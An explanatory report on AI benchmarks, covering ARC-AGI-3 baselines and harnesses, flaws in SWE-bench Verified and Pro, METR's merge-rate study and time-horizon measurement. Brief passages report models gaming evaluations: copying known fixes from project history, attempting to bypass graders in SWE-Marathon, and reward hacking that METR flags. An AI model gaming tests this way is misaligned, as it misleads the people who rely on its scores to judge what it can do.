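At the launch in March 2026, the foundation used the second-best player on each level as the human baseline. In April it switched to the median player among those who completed the level, or the slower of the middle two if the number of players was even, and it still used this baseline in November. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old baseline depended too much on luck. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice blind, and the wrong choice could put the shortest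 solution out of reach. The foundation also raised the maximum score for each level from 1.00 to 1.15 in April, so that one poor level no longer kept an otherwise excellent player below 100%. Together the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

### What "humans score 100%" means

According to the launch announcement, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person finishes every game.

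The foundation recruited members of the public in San Francisco, without selecting for skill at puzzles. Each session lasted 90 minutes. Players got one attempt at each game, with a prompt to wrap up after 20 minutes and a limit of 30. They earned a fixed fee plus $5 for every game they finished. The designers revised or dropped games that fewer than two people could finish, and tested 414 candidates to reach the final 135.

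The foundation's published results for the 25 public games cover 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of twelve finished sp80 and two of fourteen finished bp35. Time pressure explains some of the failures but probably not most of them, since half of the failed attempts across all the candidate games lasted under six minutes.

A person who finishes five levels out of eight still earns some credit, so the average score is higher than you would expect from the share of people who finish equally efficiently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

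A forum user, momom2, calls the slogan "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its analysis to get the result it wanted. momom2 objects that the baseline comes only from people who succeeded, so "humans" score 100% by definition. The accusation seems too harsh, because the foundation states the two-person rule openly and has released every recorded move from the public games. But the criticism of the slogan is fair, because if only two of twelve people could finish a game, the baseline for its last level describes only those two.

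In March this did not affect the main conclusion, because 48% is also far above 0.26%. It matters much more now that models score between 50% and 100%. A model that scores 60% is well below "human level" as the slogan defines it, but could still be doing better than most of the people who took the test.

### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

The first systems to make any progress on these games relied largely on trial and error. In the summer of 2025 the foundation held a preview contest with three hidden games. The winner scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen.

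When the full test came out in March 2026, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Newer models scored below 1% that spring. The foundation examined 160 runs by two of them and attributed their failures to recurring reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By late July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

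All of these models played in the foundation's minimal harness, which it now calls the Standard harness. Since September it has also published scores from a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which lets a model keep its private reasoning from one move to the next and use its maker's method for summarising a long history. The scores below are for the semi-private games.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Source |
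|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – | OpenAI |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% (apparently semi-private) | – | The Decoder |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – | Faisal |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |

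The contest results belong on a separate list because teams build their entries specifically for these games. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. ARC Prize (2026) describes an earlier entry from the team, which led at the end of June and had a small open model treat each game as a programming exercise. The model wrote a few lines of code, made a move, checked the result and repeated. The team found that the model performed worse with hand-made tools than when it was left to improvise.

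### Why the harness mattered so much

Astra's two scores are 37 points apart, compared with the 28 points between harnesses in the GAIA experiment. OpenAI had already explained the likely cause in July, when it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. A reasoning model produces private reasoning before each visible reply, and the foundation's harness discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the short comments it had made with them, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, which removed the model's early observations.

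OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. The foundation had blamed such failures on bad reasoning. OpenAI had seen the same confusion in Sol's games but concluded that much of it came from the harness.

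The foundation had good reason to be wary of elaborate harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build some using only a few of the public games, then tested them on the rest. With one harness, from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. A harness like that contains its designers' ideas about how to play, which help only in the games they fit.

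Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, took this approach furthest. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. With two Claude models, it scored 98.98% on the public games in July, when Sol was at 7.8% on the semi-private games. Part of the harness's score comes from reruns, in which the researchers used a stronger model on every game that had scored below 80 and kept the better result.

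In his answer to OpenAI, reported by The Decoder, Chollet rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the test, but accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers and didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3. He also accepts that different companies' models will then play under different settings, as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost. The Provider Adapter puts this policy into practice.

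### Which number describes the model

The foundation defends the 62.7% figure on the grounds that every company's model faces the same conditions. The Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve a game and leaves the choice of what to write down to the model. The foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

Astra's notes show how it tried to do this. In a game called s5i5, where coloured mechanisms change length, it invented a compressed notation to keep track of them. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" means lengthen the mechanism in colour 8 to three units, retract the one in colour 10 to two, then shorten the first to one. In another game, it used a single line to record the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. The foundation had seen other models do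 something similar but found Astra's notes unusually precise.

OpenAI's argument supports the higher score. The company trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in its products, so a test that removes the reasoning measures a system nobody uses. The common interface may also favour models trained to put everything in their visible replies, since they lose less when the reasoning is removed. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether the foundation tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it did, the July comparison between Sol and Opus 5 was unfair even on the official harness.

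The comparison with people also supports the Provider Adapter. Human players had no notepad, but nobody wiped their thoughts between moves. And the results at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before replying, suggest that much of the Standard score measures how well Astra copes with the loss of its memory. With the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the setting. With the Provider Adapter, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with reasoning effort set to "none". (The foundation runs each setting once, so small differences mean little. On the Standard harness, "none" beat "low" by 35.2% to 17.5%, which nobody would have predicted.)

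So the 99.9% score better shows whether Astra can learn these games, but the lower score is more useful for comparing models. In December, the Provider Adapter scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were both near the maximum and only 2.5 points apart, while their Standard scores differed by 20.5 points. The gap in Standard scores partly reflects skill at taking notes.

The boundary between model and harness will probably keep shifting. The technical report predicted that companies would build the best general ideas from harness research into their own products, as they had already done with step-by-step reasoning, which began as an outside technique for prompting models. A company can also run tools behind its interface without the foundation's knowledge, so the Standard harness tests the model together with anything else the company has put there.

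### Fewer moves, more money

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The benchmark caps the credit for each level, so its score can't show this.

The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, so these models differ mostly in how many games they understand. Before the launch, the foundation had expected that even a model able to finish the games would need far more exploration than a person. That is still true of systems that search by brute force.

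People are still much cheaper. Astra's run with those efficient moves cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus the $5 bonus for finishing. Since people finished only 42% of their attempts at the public games, each game completed by a person cost about $35, roughly a ninth of Astra's cost per game.

The foundation also makes a more extreme comparison with the energy a human brain uses to play one game, which would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. This exaggerates the difference, because the price customers pay for Astra covers chips, staff and profit as well as power.

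Playing with a poor memory cost more. Astra's best run on the Standard harness cost $26,098, and its most expensive one cost $49,791 but scored only 35.2%. Across the games that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter used 49% less text and ran 3.66 times as fast. All of these runs exceeded the $10,000 limit per run in the foundation's testing policy. A system built for the purpose can cost much less to run. Frieder's contest entry, which saved confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files as it played, scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with nine hours on one graphics card.

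### Why the foundation doesn't call it AGI

When the foundation published the human data, it presented the gap between people and machines as proof that AGI had not arrived. Astra closed that gap in September, by the foundation's measure of learning efficiency. The foundation called the result a major milestone and a step change in what leading models can do, but said it was still not claiming that Astra was AGI.

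The foundation said at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI, which weakens any charge that it is moving the goalposts. Its reasons are that the games are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and closed, meaning that each level has a definite end and a fixed goal that its designers chose. A new employee or a scientist often faces problems with neither property. Doing well on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a system can explore a small artificial world, work out its rules and goal, and plan efficiently within it. Whether that ability carries over to messier settings and how much of it comes from training on similar games are separate questions.

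The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it targets what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. In September the foundation had also mentioned open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves as subjects for future tests. Both will be harder to score than a game. A program can check whether a player has finished a maze, but there is no predefined answer to compare a new idea against, and the foundation has yet to explain how it would recognise one.

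## Real software repairs as a test, and the tests that grade them

Software repair is easier to grade than most paid work, because programmers already write tests for their own code. A test is a short program that runs part of a larger one and reports a failure if the result is wrong. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) used such tests to build a benchmark, *SWE-bench*, from repairs that people had already made. OpenAI released a filtered version, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024, and AI companies soon quoted its scores when they launched models. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it no longer trusted those scores.

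### From a fault report to a graded task

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. A user who finds a fault or wants a feature opens an issue, a public message describing the problem or request. Someone then writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept, or "merge". Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, since a contributor who edits the tests has probably added one that checks the fix.

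They kept each remaining candidate only if at least one of its new tests failed without the fix and passed with it, which showed that the test could detect the fault. They also dropped candidates that would not install or run. About one pull request in 40 survived, leaving 2,294 tasks.

The model receives the issue text and a copy of the project from just before the repair, but not the tests or the human fix. It has to return a patch, which lists lines to remove and lines to add. The grader applies the patch and runs the fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the human fix, and the pass-to-pass tests, which cover features that already worked. If any test in either set fails, the task counts as unsolved.

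On average, the issue is 195 words long, the project has 438,000 lines of code, and the human fix changes 33 of them. A model therefore has to find the right lines before it can fix them. The models of 2023 could not search a project themselves, so the researchers used a search program to pick files for them. Claude 2, the best model, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Even with the right files, it usually could not write the repair. It solved 4.8% when it received exactly the files that the human had edited, and 5.9% when the researchers also hid most of the irrelevant code in those files.

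### A crash in SymPy

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a good task, which comes from SymPy, a program that does algebra. SymPy's `kernS` function reads a formula typed as text. A user reported that it crashed on `(2*x)/(x-1)` and pasted in the error message, which showed that the code had used a variable called `kern` before giving it a value.

An agent would typically find the function, run the user's example to reproduce the crash, and work out how the program could reach that line with `kern` still undefined. It might then give `kern` a value earlier, or rearrange the code so that the line doesn't run when `kern` is undefined.

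The hidden test calls `kernS` with the text from the user's example and checks that the result equals 2x/(x − 1), so any repair that returns this expression passes it. A patch that only suppressed the error would fail because the function would not return the right expression. A patch that handled this formula but misread others should fail one of the older tests, if one of them covers such a formula. The developer who reviewed the task gave both the description and the test the best possible rating.

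### What happens before and after the repair

People make many of the decisions before a repair becomes a benchmark task. A user has noticed and described the fault, maintainers have agreed that it is worth fixing, and a contributor has written tests that define success. The benchmark excludes problems that nobody fixed and fixes that came without tests.

The agent also can't ask the user what they meant, and nobody reviews its patch, so code that duplicates an existing function scores as well as code that reuses it. The agent doesn't have to maintain the program a year later either, when a clumsy repair may make the next one harder. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, reports in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) that models struggle in practice to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints, and anticipate the long-term effects of a change.

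Most SWE-bench tasks are also short. Developers who reviewed a large sample for OpenAI estimated that an experienced engineer could finish 77.8% in less than an hour.

### What Verified and Pro changed

OpenAI commissioned that review because it suspected that some tasks were unfair. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user asks why a function ignores an option called `copy`. To pass the hidden test, the program must display a warning that the option is going away, in the exact words contributors chose in a discussion the agent can't see. Even an agent that understood the problem perfectly would have almost no chance of passing.

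OpenAI had 93 developers check 1,699 tasks, with three assigned to each task. They rated how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid work. OpenAI dropped a task if even one of the three saw a serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, which OpenAI concedes was probably too many, and 500 of the remainder became SWE-bench Verified. The best score of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of quick tasks, but scores also rose among tasks estimated to take the same amount of time, so removing impossible tasks probably explains much of the increase.

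Many of the 500 remaining tasks were still small. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, count 161 that need changes to only one or two lines. At the data company Scale AI, they built a harder benchmark that excludes fixes of ten lines or fewer.

| | SWE-bench | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,294 | 500 | 1,865, of which 731 are public |
| Projects | 12 | 12 | 41 |
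| Size of the human fix | 33 lines in 1.7 files on average | One or two lines in 161 tasks | 107 lines in 4.1 files on average |
| What the model reads | The issue | The issue | A rewritten issue, a list of requirements and often the names the tests expect |
| Early best score | 1.96% (Claude 2) | 33.2% (GPT-4o) | 43.6% on the public tasks (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

Pro's descriptions include extra text to make the hidden tests fair. If a test calls a function by a particular name, the description now gives that name. But the extra text also gives the model far more information about the solution than a programmer usually gets. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a rival benchmark, shows one Pro description that is 6,008 characters long and names about 39 pieces of code. Deng and colleagues accept that their test measures the ability to carry out a detailed request, not to resolve an ambiguous one.

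They also tried to keep the answers out of training data. The public tasks come from projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code, which the researchers expected to deter AI companies from training on them. They withheld another 858 tasks and took a further 276 from the private code of start-ups. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks but only 15.7% of the start-up tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 42.7% to 9.1%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of company code. Familiarity with the public projects may also have raised the models' scores on the public tasks. Because the two sets contain different tasks, we can't tell from the scores how much each factor contributed.

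### The tasks that models kept failing

Between the summer of 2025 and early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. Another team rechecked every flaw the engineers reported.

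According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026), at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, which is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. It chose those 138 because models kept failing them, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the other 362. But the flaws have a large effect on the highest scores. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 tasks, and most of those could be flawed. If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible, the maximum score would be 83.6%, and the leading models would have been within three points of it. The flaws mattered much less in 2024, when GPT-4o was failing two tasks in three.

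The ceiling was not strict, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized details of the real fixes during training, and every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. OpenAI then stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, once estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors, and its page *SWE-bench Verified* now marks the benchmark as "Flawed".

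### Four kinds of broken task

One day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urged developers not to follow it. Its author had audited 100 random Pro tasks with help from Claude and found many tests that barely checked the requested feature. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation five months later, in July 2026, after its own audit.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the audit worked. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task and found 249 to be broken,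 or 34.1% of the public set. OpenAI's figure of about 30% lies between the two.

OpenAI sorts the flaws into four kinds. The first two examples below come from its earlier audit of Verified, and the others from Pro.

- Some tests are too strict. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a working solution that calls the function something else fails.
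- Some descriptions leave out things that the tests require. One SymPy pull request fixed three faults at once, but the task describes only one of them. Models often repaired that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.
- Some tests check too little. A task from the forum software NodeBB asks for a way to register with an invitation and no email address. According to the LessWrong audit, both tests supply an email address anyway, so they never try the new feature.
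- Some descriptions are misleading. In a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, the instructions call for one space where the hidden test expects two, an example reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

The LessWrong audit also found a task whose tests preserve a programming mistake. In flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the "is not one of" comparison behaved exactly like "is one of". The project later corrected this, but the benchmark had already copied the old tests. To pass them, the program must return "false" when it checks whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, although the correct result is "true".

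These problems arise because the benchmark takes its tests from contributors, who write each one to confirm a particular change for colleagues who have followed the discussion. They have no reason to make the test accept every other valid solution.

The 30% estimate could be too low because the 445 tasks that passed the filter did not get the closer review. The engineers also found tests that check too little in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found them in 4.1%. This kind of flaw is probably the easiest for a filter to miss, because an incomplete patch that passes leaves no failure to investigate.

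### How a model can pass a broken task

The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, or 587 tasks solved, in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 512 are sound, so at least 75 of the solved tasks must be broken. Those 75 account for about 10 percentage points of the score. The minimum is 8 points using the agents' count of 200 broken tasks, and 14 using the engineers' count of 249.

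The actual share is probably larger, because few models solve every sound task. A model that solved 90% of the sound tasks would get 63 points from them and 17 from broken tasks, so it would have passed more than half of the broken ones.

That is possible because models can still pass some broken tasks. When the tests check too little, an incomplete solution passes. When they are too strict, a model can guess what they require. The name `get_annotation`, for example, resembles `get_visibility`, another function that the same tests import. A model may also have seen the real fix during training or may find it in the project's stored history. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in June because some models had copied solutions that way.

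A high score on Pro can therefore reflect both undeserved passes and undeserved failures. Scoring models only on the sound tasks would remove both, but OpenAI has not published its verdict on each task. Ganhotra (2026) objects to this omission in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an article accepted by the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. He wants every published score to come with audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI did release its reviewers' ratings of individual tasks in 2024.

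### Would the maintainers merge it?

Even a fair test checks only what its author thought to check. In March 2026 METR published a study of how many passing patches would satisfy the projects' maintainers. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 tasks and decided whether to accept each or request changes. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and the maintainers weren't told who or what had written them.

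METR also mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR used 68% as the baseline and divided every acceptance rate by it. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 50%.

On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the grader passed about 58% of the attempts, while maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

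The adjustment is based on only 47 fixes, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's standard error does not include. If the true figure were 55%, the gap would shrink to about 16 points, and if it were 81%, the gap would grow to about 30. It is therefore much more certain that there is a gap than how large it is. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

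The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches. Some patches were poor code, for example long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Some solved the problem but broke another part of the program. Others did not solve the reported problem, even though they passed every test. How often each reason applied varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that did not solve the reported problem. Claude Opus 4 often produced working code of poor quality where earlier models had failed outright, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Claude models.

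METR assumed that maintainers would also have rejected every patch that the tests rejected. OpenAI's audit a few weeks earlier gives some reason to doubt this, since it found many Verified tests that reject correct work. METR checked 31 failed patches covering 27 tasks and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one task. But METR hadn't chosen those patches at random, and OpenAI had looked specifically at tasks that models kept failing. Any other wrongly rejected patches would make the true gap somewhat smaller.

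METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and saw no reviewer comments, while human contributors normally revise a pull request until the maintainers are satisfied. Better instructions might also have prevented many complaints about style. The maintainers in the study could not run their projects' usual automatic checks and might have recognised some of the human fixes, but they agreed to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

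The study also does not show whether the gap is closing. Maintainers' acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. When METR included only models that had been the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, expects rapid progress to overtake even a large gap, because a shortfall of two to ten times soon disappears if AI capabilities double every three to six months.

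### Coding benchmarks in late 2026

Several newer benchmarks are designed to grade what SWE-bench left out. For FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026, Cognition had more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects write tasks and marking criteria, and each spent over 40 hours on a task. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and other solutions earn a weighted share of the marks. One criterion is whether the agent found every instance of a bug when the prompt mentioned only one. The maintainers did not assume that past fixes were good enough, and in 80% of the tasks the reference solution differs from the change that the project had merged.

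FrontierCode 2.0 separates leading models more widely than version 1.1 did. Eight models scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1 and between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on the new version, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 28.6%. These figures date from two weeks before the release of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents as a new high point in coding.

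Snorkel AI's benchmark addresses unfair tests differently. Its instructions read like an informal message from a colleague, and an AI agent follows experts' recipes to write tests that fit each solution. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May, avoids the problem by grading only how a program behaves. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that the agent being tested gets the user documentation and a program it can run but not read, and has to write a new program that does the same things. The 200 programs range from small utilities to the database SQLite. The agent can use any internal design, but it has to discover much of the required behaviour by experiment.

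Two benchmarks more closely resemble a job inside a company. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes one that uses private code licensed from businesses, with tasks such as calculating taxes correctly or moving customers to a new system. Each of the eight systems tested made 80 scored attempts across ten tasks, which are too few tasks to represent company software in general.

SWE-CoWork, which a team led by Xinping Lei published in November, adds colleagues to the coding tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* that each of the benchmark's 101 assignments takes place in a simulated company with 26 other employees, who hold scattered and sometimes conflicting pieces of the requirements. The two leading models passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Part of that gap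 arises because one missed requirement can spoil an assignment whose other tests all pass. The rest may reflect how hard it is to find out what everyone wants.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026) tests agents' endurance with 20 very long projects. An average attempt uses 27.2 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In 13.8% of attempts, the agent tried to bypass the grader or the intended work.

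| Benchmark, 2026 | What the agent has to do | Best result | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0, October | Change an open-source project to its maintainers' standards | 45.5% of weighted marks | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Real-SWE, September | Change a company's private code | 38.8% of attempts | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| SWE-Marathon, June | Complete a very long software project | Under 30% of tasks | Leading agents |
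| SWE-CoWork, November | Complete an assignment in a simulated company | Under 8% of assignments | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |

These scores are lower than the 80% that earlier models reached on Verified and Pro because the tasks are harder and the grading is stricter. They also can't be ranked against each other, since one is a share of marks and the others are shares of attempts or tasks.

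The choice of benchmark can change which product looks best. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with a test called DeepSWE in June, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness rose from 65 to 76 points on the firm's index. It overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, which had 73, although neither system had changed.

AI companies also report scores on private coding benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it announced a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)". As Ganhotra points out, OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe the tasks or say who had checked them. Nobody outside the company can run the kind of audit that exposed the flaws in Verified and Pro.

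## Expressing AI ability as the length of human work

One coding benchmark reports a share of marks and another a share of assignments. These are different units, and neither shows how large a job a model can handle. METR, the group behind the study of maintainers' decisions, instead measures tasks by the time a skilled person needs to do them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and plotted it against models' release dates. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit the graph with convincing many people that AI is advancing exponentially, and with helping to start a campaign to slow AI down.

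### Timing people and models on the same tasks

The 2025 version had 170 tasks, all graded automatically. Sixty-six were single steps that take a programmer 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 came mostly from HCAST, a collection of tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. The other seven were eight-hour machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. METR keeps most of the tasks private.

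| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the file of shell commands from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite part of a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs about 30 times as fast on graphics chips |

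METR hired professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they could. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The 2025 data include 558 human attempts at the longer tasks, and 286 of those attempts succeeded.

METR calculates a task's human time as the geometric mean of how long people's successful attempts took, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. When METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task's quality.

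METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests the models. The researchers use a small practice set to choose a harness for the model, then run the model six times on each task in the main set. Software flags attempts that look like reward hacking, and several people review those attempts and correct the scores. Some tasks are closely related, such as making a small crossword and making a larger one, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight.

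### The curve and its halfway point

METR now has a list of passes and failures for each model, with a human time beside each one. It fits a curve to them:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

In this formula, p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, an increase from 1 hour to 2 counts the same as an increase from 8 hours to 16. Logistic regression, a standard method, finds the values of h and β that best match the passes and failures.

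Take a model with a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. A 1-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the right-hand side is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)) ≈ 77%.

A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the same calculation with −1.2 gives a 23% chance of success. For the 80% horizon, p is 0.8 and the left-hand side is ln 4 ≈ 1.386. Dividing by the slope gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 240 minutes / 2^2.31, or about 48 minutes. This fits the 2025 results, in which 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

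If the curve held that far out, the same model's 99% horizon would be little more than a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But the calculation suggests that a 4-hour horizon is of little help to someone who can't check the work.

According to METR, a model's 50% success rate on tasks of a given length falls somewhere between solving the same half of the tasks every time and having an even chance on each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that when one system attempted the same task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would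 have been about 60%. Retrying after a failure therefore helps a user less than it would if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success.

### How long the model itself works

A 4-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person four hours, though people often take it to mean that the model can work unaided for that long. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things. Running all night does not show that an agent has an eight-hour horizon, since a person may have been able to do the same work in 20 minutes.

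METR counts a thousand 1-hour maths problems as a 1-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them among themselves. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

### A faster trend, and too few long tasks

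Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Extending this trend, they estimated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, expanded the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that last at least eight hours, up from 14. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had no new results for the oldest models and reused its earlier estimates for them. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval of 107 to 161. A doubling time of 131 days means the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold for a doubling time of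 seven months.

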